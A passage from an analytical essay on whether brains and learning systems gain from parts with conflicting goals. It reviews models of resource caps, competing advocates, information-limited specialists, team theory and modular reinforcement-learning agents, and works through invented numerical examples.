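However, two parts with different proxy goals do not necessarily conflict. Suppose that each part must favour one of two actions, and that each favours the better one in 75% of situations. They never disagree if they are wrong in the same situations, but they disagree in half of all situations if they are never wrong together. So we cannot infer how often two goals conflict from the fact that each serves the whole on average. But a second part can improve the choice between the two actions only if it sometimes disagrees with the first.

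Proxy goals produce conflict only if they belong to separate parts that each influence behaviour. The animal must also meet situations in which an action that serves one goal harms the other. A part that seeks food and a part that seeks water have no reason to conflict while the animal finds both at the same river, but they may conflict if the river dries up and the animal can look for only one at a time. Each part must also keep pursuing its own goal in those situations, because the conflict would disappear if a part could tell when its goal was misleading and give way.

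Even then, as in the approach-or-avoid example, conflict helps only if some limit prevents a single agent from weighing both goals. Neither Samuelson and Swinkels nor Singh and colleagues include such a limit. Researchers have built learners whose modules have separate rewards, but the bird uses a single planner to pursue both worms and novelty. Seeking novelty helps the bird because its model of the grid is limited, but that limit gives it no reason to have separate parts that compete over where to go.

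## Competing brain systems with private information and a limited energy supply

A brain that does several things at once has separate circuits that must share a supply of energy, unlike the novelty-seeking bird with its single planner. The brain uses about 20% of a person's energy at rest, and neurons cannot store glucose, their normal fuel. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models this as a problem in the economics of organisations. A coordinator divides a fixed supply among brain systems that each work on their own task, and each system has information about how much its task requires that the coordinator lacks. The coordinator represents regions at the front of the brain that become more active when people do two tasks at once.

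### Dividing a fixed supply

In the model, a person performs three tasks at once. Task 0 is a simple movement, such as lifting an object, and the coordinator knows what it needs. Tasks 1 and 2 are harder mental tasks, such as recognising a face and following speech. If task l needs θ_l units and its system receives x_l, the system's payoff is

Π_l = −(x_l − θ_l)²/β_l.

A shortfall matters less if β_l is large. Each system pursues only its own payoff. The coordinator pursues the whole's objective, which is the sum Π_0 + Π_1 + Π_2, and it must respect the limit

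x_0 + x_1 + x_2 ≤ k.

If the coordinator knew all three needs, and they exceeded the supply, the best division would be

x_l = θ_l − (β_l/(β_0 + β_1 + β_2)) × (θ_0 + θ_1 + θ_2 − k),

provided that this gives no task a negative amount. Every task then goes short, including the easy ones.

In an invented example, the energy supply is 24 units and the movement could use all of them. A shortfall in the movement counts half as much as one in a mental task (β_0 is 2, while β_1 and β_2 are 1). Each mental task needs between 0 and 12 units, with every amount equally likely. If the two tasks need 3 and 8 units, the total need is 35 and the shortage is 11. Under the formula, each mental task gets 2.75 units less than it needs and the movement gets 5.5 less, so the two mental systems receive 0.25 and 5.25 units.

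This division fails if the coordinator has to rely on selfish systems to report their needs. System 1 would receive three-quarters of the need it reports, minus a quarter of the need system 2 reports. If system 2 truthfully reports 8 units, system 1 can get the full 3 units it needs by reporting 6⅔.

### Why the best rule is a cap

Alonso and colleagues look for the best rule under which a system can never gain by misreporting its needs, whatever the other system does. They also require that, once the needs are known, no other division of the energy would suit the coordinator and all the systems better. Earlier work on rationing implies that any such rule gives each system what it requests up to a cap, which can depend only on the other system's request. A system can't gain by misreporting because it gets everything it needs up to the cap and can't raise the cap by requesting more.

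The remaining problem is how high to set the caps. Suppose that system 1 asks for 3 units and gets them. Raising system 2's cap, y, makes a difference only when system 2 needs more than y. In those cases its need averages (12 + y)/2, so its average shortfall is (12 − y)/2. The movement receives the remaining 21 − y units and falls short by 3 + y, which counts half. The best cap makes an extra unit equally valuable in both places:

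(12 − y)/2 = (3 + y)/2,

so y is 4.5. By the same reasoning, if system 1 asks for θ_1 units, system 2's cap is 6 − θ_1/2. The cap falls by half a unit for every extra unit that system 1 requests, until it reaches 4. Each system can always have 4 units, and it can get more only if the other asks for less than 4.

The table compares this rule with the division the coordinator would choose if it knew the needs. The loss is the negative of the sum of the three payoffs, so smaller is better.

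| Needs of systems 1 and 2 | Units under caps (1, 2, movement) | Loss | Units with known needs (1, 2, movement) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2, 3, 19 | 12.5 | 0.75, 1.75, 21.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 and 8 | 3, 4.5, 16.5 | 40.4 | 0.25, 5.25, 18.5 | 30.25 |
| 6 and 10 | 4, 4, 16 | 72 | 2, 6, 16 | 64 |

Averaged over all possible needs, the loss is 51.4 under the caps, about 21% higher than the 42.7 with known needs. In an example by Alonso and colleagues with three equally important tasks, the caps raise the loss by about 17%. Rules that serve the systems in a strict order of priority raise it by about 59% or 66%, depending on the order.

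A brain could apply the caps without explicit reports. The coordinator can supply all three systems at steady rates and treat continued consumption as a sign of unmet need. In the invented case, it would send one unit per moment for 24 moments, with a sixth of each unit going to each mental system and the rest to the movement. If one mental system needs 3 units, it stops consuming after 18 moments. The coordinator then sends a quarter of the remaining 6 units to the other mental system, bringing its total to its cap of 4.5. The systems only have to follow what Alonso and colleagues call a "grab until satiated" procedure.

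### The behaviour it predicts

People should perform easy mental tasks perfectly even while doing something else, and do worse once a task needs more than its cap. If the needs were known, performance would fall somewhat short on every task, and by the same amount on two equally important mental tasks, however much they differed in difficulty. Alonso and colleagues cite brain-scanning experiments in which people did better at the easier of two tasks, which is consistent with the caps.

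The model also predicts inertia. The coordinator doesn't know in advance how hard each task tends to be, so it learns from past needs. Suppose experience convinces it that system 2 may need up to 18 units instead of 12. It then raises the amount it guarantees system 2 from 4 units to 8 and lowers system 1's from 4 to 2. If task 1 now becomes the hard one, it will be short of resources until the coordinator learns of the change. In experiments, people are slower and make more mistakes just after switching tasks, and the system that was busy before the switch stays active for a while. The model explains this as the result of a reasonable guess based on past needs, while psychologists often attribute it to a cost of switching.

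Brocas and Carrillo (2008), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, apply the same approach to spending and work. In their model, the brain has two systems that differ in what they know, how far ahead they look and how strongly temptations attract them. When the systems differ in knowledge and foresight, the less informed one allows more consumption only in return for more work, a rule that Brocas and Carrillo summarise in an earlier working paper as "work more today if you want to consume more today". When the systems differ in knowledge and response to temptation, the less informed one sets a cap on consumption.

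Both models derive rules for managing a conflict, but they assume that the conflict exists. To derive it, a model would have to start with one objective, let the designer choose between parts that share it and parts that do not, and show that the opposed parts score strictly higher. In the invented case, the opposed parts score lower. If both mental systems pursued the whole's objective, they would gain nothing by misreporting, because the full-information division already maximises that objective. The coordinator could then use their reports to reduce the average loss to 42.7. Private information therefore creates no need for conflict, and the caps only limit the harm that conflict does.

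Alonso and colleagues come closest to treating the brain's division into systems as a choice when they ask whether one system should handle both mental tasks. The combined system's objective includes both tasks but not the movement, so the coordinator caps its total resources. The system knows what each task needs, so it can divide its share well. With separate systems, the coordinator learns each task's need instead of only the sum, and can move resources to the movement when one task turns out to be easy. They prove that the combined system is better if the mental tasks matter little compared with the movement, and that separate systems are better if the mental tasks matter a lot.

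In the invented case, the combined system has an average loss of 46.6, against 51.4 for the separate ones. The separate systems have a lower loss only when each mental task counts for more than about 12.5 times as much as the movement, and then it is at most about 0.3% lower. With either arrangement, the coordinator still faces at least one system that neglects the movement. The comparison takes the systems' selfishness as given and shows how many of them to have.

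### Why would the systems be selfish?

Alonso and colleagues take the brain's architecture as given, but they acknowledge economists' frequent objection that a brain's systems share one fate and so should have no reason to misstate their needs. Whether or not "selfish" merely describes how the circuits behave, the model needs a reason for them to behave that way. Alonso and colleagues give three replies to the objection.

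Alonso and colleagues appeal to neural Darwinism, in which groups of neurons within a brain compete for stimulation and reward. On their reading, evolution favours the fitness of neuronal groups rather than the individual's. But groups of neurons leave no offspring, so selection can change the rules of the contest to suit the whole animal. If those rules still reward selfish groups, we need to know why nothing better was available. Alonso and colleagues also cite Livnat and Pippenger's 2006 model as showing the advantages of modules with opposed objectives. That may be a reason to expect conflict somewhere in a brain, but it doesn't explain why these particular systems should ignore one another's need for energy. Because Alonso and colleagues use the 2006 result to justify their model, the model cannot count as independent support for that result.

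The second reply is that cooperation would require more connections or more sophisticated systems. A cooperative system would have to signal its needs to the coordinator, or work out when its resources would be more useful elsewhere. Connections use a lot of energy, and a selfish system can consume until it has enough. This is the paper's best argument, because it identifies a limit that could make conflict optimal.

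However, a system can be less selfish without becoming more complicated. Suppose each mental system stops consuming when it is one unit short of what it needs. The last unit does little for its own task, while the movement is always short of resources when either mental system consumes anything. With needs of 2 and 3, the loss falls from 12.5 to 6.5, close to the 6.25 possible with full information. Over all possible needs, it falls from 51.4 to 47.9, even if the coordinator doesn't adjust its caps. The systems still have no information about each other and need no new connections, only a different stopping threshold, which selection could presumably adjust.

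This is a serious problem because every part of an optimal design is a best response to the other parts. A bounded-optimal brain in this model would therefore not contain systems that consume until they are satisfied, unless a higher threshold for consuming would itself use scarce resources. Alonso and colleagues do not suggest that it would.

Their third reply is that selfish systems explain the evidence. They say that perfect performance on easy tasks and inertia after a switch follow from their model but would not arise if the systems had common objectives. That is true if cooperative systems can tell the coordinator their needs, but the evidence fits a shortage of communication at least as well as it fits selfishness. Suppose cooperative systems cannot tell the coordinator anything before it divides the supply, and unused resources do no harm. In the invented case, the coordinator would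 then do best to give each mental system a fixed amount of about 3.2 units. The systems would perform perfectly on tasks that need less than this and less well on harder ones. The coordinator would also show inertia, because it would have to guess future needs from past ones.

### Advocates for opposite causes

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) do derive opposed objectives in *Advocates*. They start with one decision-maker who wants a well-informed decision and ask how to pay the people who gather the evidence. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate and extend this model in *Sequential Advocacy*.

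The decision-maker can raise a budget, cut it or leave it alone. With probability α there is a good reason to raise it, and independently, with the same probability, there is a good reason to cut it. Investigating one side takes effort that the investigator values at K. If a reason exists, the investigator finds it with probability q, so the chance of finding evidence on one side is x = αq. The decision-maker raises the budget if there is evidence only for raising it, cuts it if there is evidence only for cutting it, and otherwise leaves it alone. Investigators cannot forge or hide evidence. Their pay cannot be negative, and it can depend only on the decision, because nobody can prove afterwards how hard they worked or what they found.

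Suppose first that two advocates investigate, one for each side, and that each is paid only if the decision goes their way. An advocate who works wins if they find evidence and the other doesn't, which has probability x(1 − x). One who doesn't work never wins. The lowest reward that makes the work worthwhile is therefore

w = K/(x(1 − x)).

The advocate's expected pay is exactly K. Both sides are investigated for 2K, the least that anyone would accept for the work.

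A single neutral investigator would have to look into both sides. If they find evidence on both, the budget stays the same, just as if they had found nothing. Paying them for leaving the budget alone would reward idleness, so suppose they earn w whenever the budget changes. If they must decide at the start which sides to investigate, working on both yields 2x(1 − x)w − 2K on average, and working on one yields xw − K. They will do the full job only if

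x(1 − 2x)w ≥ K.

If x is a half or more, no reward is large enough. If x is smaller, the smallest reward that is large enough gives the investigator 2K(1 − x)/(1 − 2x) on average, which is always more than 2K.

For example, let x be 0.25 and K be 3. Each advocate needs a reward of 16 for winning and wins with probability 0.1875, so its expected reward is 3, and the pair's is 6. A neutral investigator offered 16 would expect a net gain of 1 from working on one side and nothing from working on both. The reward must rise to 24 for it to work on both sides. Since the budget changes with probability 0.375, the investigator's expected reward is then 9, which is 50% more than the two advocates receive together.

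The problem is worse if the neutral investigator can examine one side before deciding whether to examine the other. An investigator who has found a reason to raise the budget will look for a reason to cut it only if leaving the budget alone pays more than changing it. An investigator who has found nothing will continue only if changing the budget pays more. No payment based on the decision can meet both conditions, so no such payment can get the investigator to examine both sides every time.

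Dewatripont and Tirole derive the opposition between the advocates by showing that a neutral alternative does worse. The scarce resource is information on which to base rewards. If the decision-maker could verify each piece of evidence and pay K/x for it, one neutral investigator would do both jobs for 2K. But they still assume a different conflict, between the decision-maker and whoever does the work. If the investigators did not mind the effort, or cared about the decision as the decision-maker does, there would be no need to set them against each other.

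The advantage also depends on timing. Beniers and colleagues allow two periods of searching, with evidence possibly emerging in the first. Once one advocate has found something, the other can at best keep the budget the same. To keep both searching, the decision-maker must therefore also reward them when the budget doesn't change, so an advocate can be rewarded without searching. If α and q are both a half and each period's effort is worth 3, each advocate's expected reward exceeds the value of their effort by 12.75. This surplus disappears if one advocate searches in the first period and the other in the second, because the second advocate's reward can depend on what the first one found. But each side then gets only one period of investigation.

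### Is there anything like effort and pay in a brain?

A brain circuit that looks for signs of danger uses energy, but the energy belongs to the whole animal, and the circuit itself gains nothing by resting. Selection can also wire the circuit to search whenever searching benefits the animal, without rewarding it for doing so. The most literal counterpart to K would come from Alonso and colleagues' model, in which energy spent on one task is unavailable for others. A circuit with several tasks might then neglect the search for danger, but only if we again assume that it gives more weight to its other tasks than the whole animal does.

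Reward by outcome has a better counterpart in learning. If experience strengthens or weakens a circuit's connections according to what the animal did, finding evidence that cancels other evidence may not strengthen the circuit. Suppose a single circuit gathers signs of both food and danger, and learning strengthens it only when its evidence tips the animal into approaching or retreating. If the circuit found strong signs of both, the animal would stay where it was and the search would not strengthen the circuit. Two circuits, one strengthened when the animal approaches and the other when it retreats, would learn to search for signs of food and danger respectively.

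This analogy requires the learning signal to depend only on the decision. But an animal also finds out whether the food was good and whether the cat pounced, so learning can reward a circuit for being right. Selection could also build in a learning signal that rewards detecting danger, whether or not the animal then runs away. For the analogy to explain conflict, a biologist would have to show that such signals were unavailable or used too much energy. The two circuits could be mere detectors, like receptors for heat and cold, unless each pushes for its own side even when the other side's evidence is better.

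*Partisan Advocates*, a later economic analysis, weakens the link to decision-based pay. It finds that partisan agents are less expensive to hire than impartial ones even when contracts can depend on the information they provide. But it assumes that the partisans already care which decision is made. A decision-maker may save money by recruiting existing partisans, but a brain has to build its own, and the analysis doesn't cover what that would take.

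### Dividing a decision among agents who disagree

In *Divide and conquer*, Settepanella, Amendola and colleagues (2022) ask what a principal can achieve with agents whose preferences it can neither change nor overrule. The principal splits a decision into several smaller ones, called policies, and gives each to one agent. The agents then take turns setting their policies to whatever they like best, given how the other policies are currently set. An outcome is stable if no agent wants to change the part it controls.

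In one example, the first policy can be set to 0, 1 or 2, and the second to 0 or 1. The outcome 11, in which both policies are set to 1, is no agent's favourite. Agent A prefers 00, but when the second policy is 1, it likes 1 best for the first. Agent B prefers 21, and when the first policy is 1, it likes 1 best for the second. If each controls the policy on which it happens to agree with the principal, A the first and B the second, they reach 11 from any starting point and stay there. A bad division of control can produce a cycle. If B controls the first policy and a third agent, C, controls the second, the outcome moves from 21 to 20, 00, 01 and back to 21.

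For n policies with two settings each and h agents with random preferences, the chance that every policy has at least one agent who favours the principal's setting, given the principal's choices for the rest, is

(1 − 1/2^h)^n.

With eight policies, this probability is about 60% for four agents and 97% for eight. If there are many agents and the principal can leave some of them idle, it is close to the chance that the principal can make its favourite outcome stable. Diversity helps because it makes a suitable agent more likely to be available for each policy.

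In a brain, selection could therefore get good behaviour from parts that don't share the whole's objective, by controlling which part decides what. This doesn't mean that such parts are better than cooperative ones, since in the simulations by Settepanella and colleagues, the principal's success approaches 100% as the agents' preferences come closer to its own. The principal also has to know every agent's preferences in full. Selection could perhaps find a good division of decisions by trial and error, without that knowledge, but if it can also change the parts' preferences, it doesn't need to work around them.

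## When resource limits produce specialists that share one goal

A designer who can choose the parts' preferences can give every part the whole's objective. In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, Gottwald and Braun (2018) study systems whose parts all work for the same payoff but can each process only a little information. They find that the best arrangements usually consist of specialists and of coordinators that decide which specialist handles what.

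### The cost of processing information

A unit in this model observes a situation w and takes an action a. Before it observes anything, it has a habit, or *prior*, which gives each action a probability q(a). Once it has observed the situation, it takes action a with probability p(a|w). It chooses these probabilities to maximise

E[U] − (1/β) D_KL(p(a|w) || q(a)).

U(a, w) is the payoff of action a in situation w, and E[U] is the average payoff. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the unit departs from its habit. In a single situation it is

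D_KL = Σ p(a|w) log2(p(a|w)/q(a)),

where Σ adds up the terms for all the actions, and the unit's cost depends on the average over situations. A unit that always follows its habit processes 0 bits. One that habitually picks either of two actions with equal probability, but settles on one of them after looking, processes 1 bit.

The number β sets the exchange rate between payoff and information. At β = 0 the unit can only follow its habit, and as β grows it approaches perfect rationality. For any β, the best rule is

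p(a|w) = q(a) × 2^(βU(a, w)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An advantage of 1/β in payoff therefore doubles an action's odds compared with habit. The designer can also fix a maximum number of bits and then find the β that respects it, as Gottwald and Braun do when they compare systems.

The best habit matches how often the unit ends up taking each action. With that habit, the average divergence equals the *mutual information* between situation and action, which is the number of bits an observer would learn about the situation from seeing only the action. Gottwald and Braun use this quantity as a stand-in for any resource, on the grounds that processing more information always takes more of that resource.

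### An illustration: one selector and two specialists

In an invented example, four situations are equally likely, and each has one right action, worth 1. Any other action is worth 0. Being right every time takes log2 4 = 2 bits. If a single unit can process only 1 bit, it does best to take the right action with some probability p and to spread its mistakes evenly over the other three actions. It then processes

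2 − H(p) − (1 − p) log2 3 bits,

where H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p). This equals 1 when p is about 0.81, so the unit is right about 81% of the time.

Now suppose that three such units work together, all with the goal of choosing the right action. A selector uses its 1 bit to determine whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. It passes the first two to specialist A and the last two to specialist B. The specialist that receives the situation uses 1 bit to tell its two cases apart. The system always chooses the right action, although no unit processes more than 1 bit.

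Gottwald and Braun measure specialisation as 1 − H[q]/log2 N, where H[q] is the uncertainty in a unit's habit and N is the number of actions it could take. A unit that uses every action equally often scores 0, and one that always takes the same action scores 1. Each specialist in the illustration uses two of the four actions, so it scores 0.5.

The comparison flatters the divided system, which processes 2 bits per decision. A single unit that could process 2 bits would also be right every time. This holds generally. If W is the situation, X the specialist that the selector picks, and A the final action, then

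I(W; A) ≤ I(W; X) + I(W; A | X).

The left side is the information that a single unit would need to behave exactly as the divided system does. The right side is the information the selector processes plus the average amount the chosen specialist processes. Division therefore helps only because the limit applies to each unit separately. A brain limited only in total processing would not have this reason to divide its decisions. *Information Efficiency of Scientific Automation* (2025) contains a similar identity for research systems that can do a fixed amount of work. It treats an undivided generalist as a set of one module, in which case the limit on what the divided system can learn reduces exactly to the generalist's limit.

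### Ten agents in a call centre

In Gottwald and Braun's example, a call centre receives 24 kinds of call across three topics, such as telephone, internet and television. Each topic has two subcategories, with four kinds of call in each. The ideal answer to a call is worth 1, an answer meant for another call in the same subcategory 0.85, one meant for the topic's other subcategory 0.7, and any other answer 0. Handling every call perfectly takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, which is more than any agent in the example can process.

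In one arrangement of the 10 agents, the first agent passes each call to one of three second-level agents, which passes it to one of six specialists to answer. Every caller would get the ideal answer if the first agent could process 1.6 bits, each second-level agent 1 bit and each specialist 2 bits, because log2 3 + 1 + 2 = log2 24. A lone agent with 2 bits could average at most about 0.88.

Gottwald and Braun set much tighter limits of 1.6 bits for the first agent and 0.1 bits for each of the others. The best habits still follow the structure of the calls. The first agent picks the topic, the second-level agent leans towards a subcategory, and each specialist habitually gives one of four answers. This hierarchy outperforms an arrangement in which two selectors both hear the call and jointly choose one of eight specialists, because the second selector is too weak to be useful. If the first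 agent has 1 bit and the second 0.5, the arrangement with two selectors does better. The first agent can no longer reliably tell the three topics apart, and the two selectors share the sorting.

Two other arrangements do considerably worse. In one, a single agent hears the customer and passes a summary to the other agents. In the other, several agents deal with the customer but can pass information only to a single agent, who must choose among all 24 answers.

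Under the tight limits, the hierarchy helps only modestly. Any call uses at most 1.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.8 bits of processing, so by the inequality above the average payoff can't exceed about 0.86. The first agent could average about 0.83 alone.

Gottwald and Braun also try giving the first agent only 0.4 bits and the second-level agents 2.6 bits each. If each second-level agent can reach only two of the specialists, the second level can't correct the first agent's errors. If each can reach all six, in the best solution the second level ignores the first agent and distributes the calls itself. The first agent then has no influence, but its only objective in the model is the common payoff, so by its own standard it is better off.

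### Which arrangements do best

For a broader comparison, Gottwald and Braun simulate every arrangement their rules allow with up to three steps and 10 agents. They use 12 payoff functions, each with 20 situations and 20 actions. In some, every situation has a different right action. In others, several situations share the same right action (a cook boils all vegetables but serves all fruit raw), or one situation has several right actions (a hand can grasp an object in many ways). They combine the payoff functions with 148 sets of limits, mostly between 0 and 3 bits per agent.

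The best arrangement has two selectors side by side and eight specialists. Two versions of the hierarchy of one, three and six agents come next. In the top six arrangements, each step has more agents than the one before, and every agent observes the situation directly. Among the top arrangements, the ranking almost exactly follows how specialised the final agents are. In the worst arrangements, the final agents receive only what other agents pass on.

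Gottwald and Braun derive the distinction between workers and managers in an organisation, which economists and management theorists have usually assumed from the start. The same formula describes every unit, but some units end up choosing who acts while others act. The best arrangements have similar scores, however. When one agent has more capacity than the rest, a single selector with nine specialists also does well, and so does one agent who does everything. Gottwald and Braun acknowledge that all of their conditions give most agents equal capacity, which favours arrangements that spread the work evenly. Their search method also isn't guaranteed to find the best rules for each arrangement.

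The model leaves out the resources needed to run more agents and send messages between them. If extra units use energy, as they do in a brain, the best number of specialists may be much lower. *The Division of Understanding* (2026), a model of how firms organise knowledge, includes the labour of coordination. At a port, for example, a customs delay affects both the berths and the trains, so separate specialists need someone to coordinate their tasks. The firm picks the organisation that needs the least labour for each unit of output. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) argues that a group benefits from division of labour when it can usefully split a task into subtasks and recombine the results. It also notes that specialisation can become irreversible, so that members can't do without one another, as happened when single cells evolved into many-celled bodies.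 Such specialists have more reason to cooperate than generalists do.

*An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems* (2019), from the same research group, describes a learning rule that finds a good way to divide the problem among specialists while the system operates, so nobody has to work out the division in advance. *Specialization in Hierarchical Learning Systems* (2020) extends the rule to tasks that include classification and reinforcement learning.

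Recent machine-learning research uses closely related ideas. In a mixture-of-experts network, a router sends each piece of input to one or more of many subnetworks, called experts. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) measures specialisation by how much the identity of the chosen expert reveals about the input, which corresponds to the information that the selector processes in the illustration. This measure is 0 if the router ignores the input, and log N if the router uses all N experts equally often and the input always determines the expert. It reflects only which expert handles which input, so experts can be highly specialised without having different interests.

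### Teams with one payoff

In the 1950s, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began to study groups whose members share one goal. Radner (2018) defines a *team* as several decision-makers with common interests and beliefs, who control different decisions and may have different information. If member i observes z_i and chooses u_i = g_i(z_i), the problem is to find the rules g_1, ..., g_n that maximise the average of a single payoff J. Ho and Chu contrast teams with organisations whose members each pursue a different goal.

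The approach-or-avoid animal can be a team in this sense, because its two parts can share one payoff even though they observe different signals. The difference in signals is enough to make them push in opposite directions.

Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, ask how much a team needs to communicate. They imagine an engineer who programs limited-capacity computers to run several enterprises. A resource manager knows the total supply of a scarce resource and divides it among the enterprises. Each enterprise manager knows how productive that enterprise is and makes a local decision, such as which production technique to use. All the managers share the goal of maximizing an index of total output.

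Groves and Radner compare four levels of communication:

| Communication | What the enterprise managers know | What the resource manager knows |
|---|---|---|
| None | their own productivity | the supply |
| One exchange of a price and demands | their own productivity and the supply | the supply and each enterprise's demand |
| Full reports to the centre | their own productivity and the supply | the supply and each enterprise's productivity |
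| Complete | everything | everything |

If output is a quadratic function of the decisions, exchanging a price and demands once works exactly as well as sending full reports to the centre. As the number of enterprises grows, the share of the benefit lost compared with complete communication approaches zero. The coordinator in Alonso and colleagues' model of the brain faces a similar allocation problem, but it needs caps because the brain's systems would exaggerate their needs. Groves and Radner's managers are programmed computers, so their messages can be both short and reliable.

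In this model, the best managers do not maximise their own enterprise's profit at any price common to all enterprises. Suppose two enterprises share a fixed supply. At the announced price, one manager wants 10 units more than usual and the other wants the usual amount. Because the supply is fixed, the first manager receives at most 5 extra units under the best rule. To serve the team, that manager would pick the technique that suits the amount it can expect to receive, rather than the one that would maximise profit with 10 extra units.

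Groves and Radner mention that if profit were defined differently, with prices that depend on the quantity delivered, self-interested managers would make the team's best decisions. A designer can therefore sometimes build a good system from selfish parts by choosing their payoffs carefully. But selfishness has no advantage here, because it only reproduces what a team would do.

The best rules can be hard to find even when all the agents share one goal. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts Radner's result that linear rules are optimal if the loss is quadratic and all the random quantities follow normal distributions. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

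### How to tell specialists from opponents

Specialists with a common goal can look like rivals. Edge's *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions* describes the brain as a machine built of conflicting parts, like a democracy whose parties each believe they know the right way to solve the problem. Such parties may want the same result even though they disagree about how to reach it.

Gottwald and Braun's formula suggests a way to tell units with different habits from units with different goals. Suppose the whole animal's payoff is 1 higher for avoiding a place than for approaching it. Units A and B share this payoff, but A habitually approaches 90% of the time and B habitually avoids 90% of the time. Units C and D have no habitual preference, but C gains 1 from approaching and D gains 1 from avoiding. The table gives the probability that each unit favours avoiding in this invented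 example.

| Unit | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shared goal, habit of approaching | 10% | 18% | 78% | 99% |
| B: shared goal, habit of avoiding | 90% | 95% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| C: gains from approaching | 50% | 33% | 3% | 0.1% |
| D: gains from avoiding | 50% | 67% | 97% | 99.9% |

When the units can process more information, A and B come to agree, while C and D move further apart. So if two parts disagree less when they have more time or attention, they are more likely to be specialists than opponents. This test can fail if a specialist's habit gives an action zero probability. In the four-situation example, specialist A could never take the right action in the third situation, however large β became, unless its habit also changed.

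### What would set the specialists against each other

Suppose the designer may also give each unit its own goal. Whatever that goal is, the unit will follow some rule that turns what it observes into actions, and Gottwald and Braun's limits apply to this rule, not to the goal. A search through all the rules within the limits therefore already includes everything that units with opposed goals could do, so such units might match the best system but could never beat it. Units that all pursue the common payoff also have no reason to depart from the best rules, because no unit can raise that payoff by changing its own rule alone.

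The argument assumes that a unit in the model uses up its limited capacity when it departs from habit, but not when it uses the payoff function U, however complicated U is. In a real brain, the circuits that work out what serves the whole animal would need neurons and energy too. Opposed parts can have an advantage only if limits of this kind make some shared-goal designs impossible or too resource-intensive.

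The clearest such limit prevents a part from representing the common payoff. A circuit that receives signals about food, but none about danger or how the animal fares afterwards, can learn to get food but not to balance food against safety. A limit on the number of components can have this effect too, because comparing food with danger takes gates that a narrower part would leave free for other work. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* describes agents built from parts that are each dedicated to a separate need.

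Narrow parts also need a way to combine their separate demands into a good decision. A fixed rule can do this, such as the ceiling on each push in the approach-or-avoid example.

A fixed rule for combining recommendations doesn't create conflict by itself. Suppose the best movement is the sum of two signals, +3 and −2, and each part of the brain observes only one of them. The muscles carry out the average of the two parts' recommendations. If the parts share one goal, they will recommend +6 and −4, which average to +1, the right movement. Each part doubles its signal to correct for the averaging, though the two appear to be exaggerating in opposite directions. If the muscles added the recommendations instead, the parts would do best to recommend +3 and −2. A part whose only goal was to move forward as much as possible would make the largest recommendation it could under either rule.

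Livnat and Pippenger attribute the conflict in their optimal system to "natural physiological limitations". That phrase could cover either a cap on how much each unit can process, which in Gottwald and Braun's model produces specialists without conflicting goals, or a shortage of components that keeps parts from representing the whole system's objective. If Livnat and Pippenger are claiming that conflict gives a strict advantage, their limits must rule out the designs with a shared goal that would perform as well. The limit on network complexity in their 2008 paper could rule them out, because gates that compute the common payoff count towards the total, but the paper's theorem doesn't show that it does.

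## Learning systems whose modules have separate rewards

Even if a brain has room for a design whose parts all share one goal, the animal may die before it learns that design, because learning takes experience and the animal can starve or be killed by a predator in the meantime. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) reports simulations of agents that had to keep several bodily needs in balance. Agents with a separate learner for each need did better overall than agents with a single learner and one combined measure of success. They explored without being told to, coped better with a changing environment, and kept their needs in balance even as the number of needs grew.

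### Four needs and one body

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the experiment. A simulated animal lives on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner. It has four internal levels, such as water and sugar, which start at 0.5 and have a target of 5. Each level falls by 0.004 per step and rises by the amount of the matching resource on the square the animal moves to. Resources never run out, but while the animal stays near one, its other three levels fall.

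The animal sees its own levels and the three-by-three block of squares around it. It starts in the middle of the grid, where there is almost nothing to find, and has one run of 30,000 steps to learn.

Both kinds of agent use deep Q-networks. These are neural networks that estimate a Q-value for each possible move, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it makes that move and then acts as well as possible. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. If d_i is the distance of level i from its target, the single learner's reward at each step is the fall in a combined drive,

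D = √(d_1⁴ + d_2⁴ + d_3⁴ + d_4⁴).

The modular agent has four networks, and the reward of network i is the fall in d_i² alone. The agent adds up the four Q-values for each move and takes the move with the highest sum:

a* = argmax over a of [Q_1(a) + Q_2(a) + Q_3(a) + Q_4(a)].

Suppose the animal is standing at the food. The food module assigns a value of 3 to staying and 2 to leaving, while the water module assigns 0 to staying and 0.5 to leaving. Adding the modules' values gives 3 for staying and 2.5 for leaving, so the animal stays. Once the water level has dropped and the water module assigns 2 to leaving, the total for leaving is 4, and the animal leaves.

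The modules are agents in conflict by the definition used so far, because each learns whatever routes serve its own need and the animal can't be in two corners at once. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes the subagents in the 2023 study as competing when the agent selects an action. However, these modules don't exaggerate, whereas the selfish brain systems in Alonso and colleagues' model would do so without caps. Each module is trained only to estimate its own future reward, not to influence the sum.

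Dulberg and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by giving the modular agent and the single learner the same inputs, learning rate and amount of memory for past experience, and about 1.09 million adjustable parameters each. Both agents also use the discount on future rewards that suited the single learner best. The comparison is still unequal in one respect, because the modular agent receives four separate reward numbers at every step and the single learner receives only one.

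### What the modular agent did better

Dulberg and colleagues measured performance as the sum of the four distances from target, averaged over the second half of the run. This score is treated here as the objective of the whole system. Neither agent's reward matches it exactly, so even the single learner optimizes a proxy for it.

In the first experiment, the agents began by moving entirely at random, and the share of random moves then fell to 1%. The experimenters varied how long this took, from one step to 10,000, or up to a third of the run. The single learner did better with longer random exploration. The modular agent did about equally well whatever the length, and with only one step it matched or beat the best single learners, so it did not need a long exploratory phase.

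In the second experiment, the experimenters fixed one of the levels at 20 halfway through the run. The modular agent kept the other three close to their targets, but the single learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

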